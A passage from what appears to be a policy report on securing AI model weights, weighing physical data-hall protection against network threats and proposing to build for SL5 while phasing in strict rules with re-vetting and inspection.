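A second objection is that guarding the data hall protects the wrong thing. Most known attacks on companies come over a network, and stolen research ideas can stay useful for longer than stolen weights. RAND considers ideas harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and systems, though it thinks companies can reduce the risk substantially. This objection is a good reason to deal with copies of weights on laptops before paying for shielded racks, but a weaker reason to leave the data hall unguarded, because an attacker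 who can't get in over the network will look for someone with a badge.

As a compromise, the task force proposes building for SL5 now and applying the strict rules only when a model is valuable enough to need them. This avoids years of unnecessary cost, but it assumes that the site is clean when the rules begin. An agent the company hired during the looser period would still be working there, and a device a builder hid in the ceiling would still be in place. The company would therefore have to vet existing staff again and inspect the hall as if it were new during the six months before the rules take effect.
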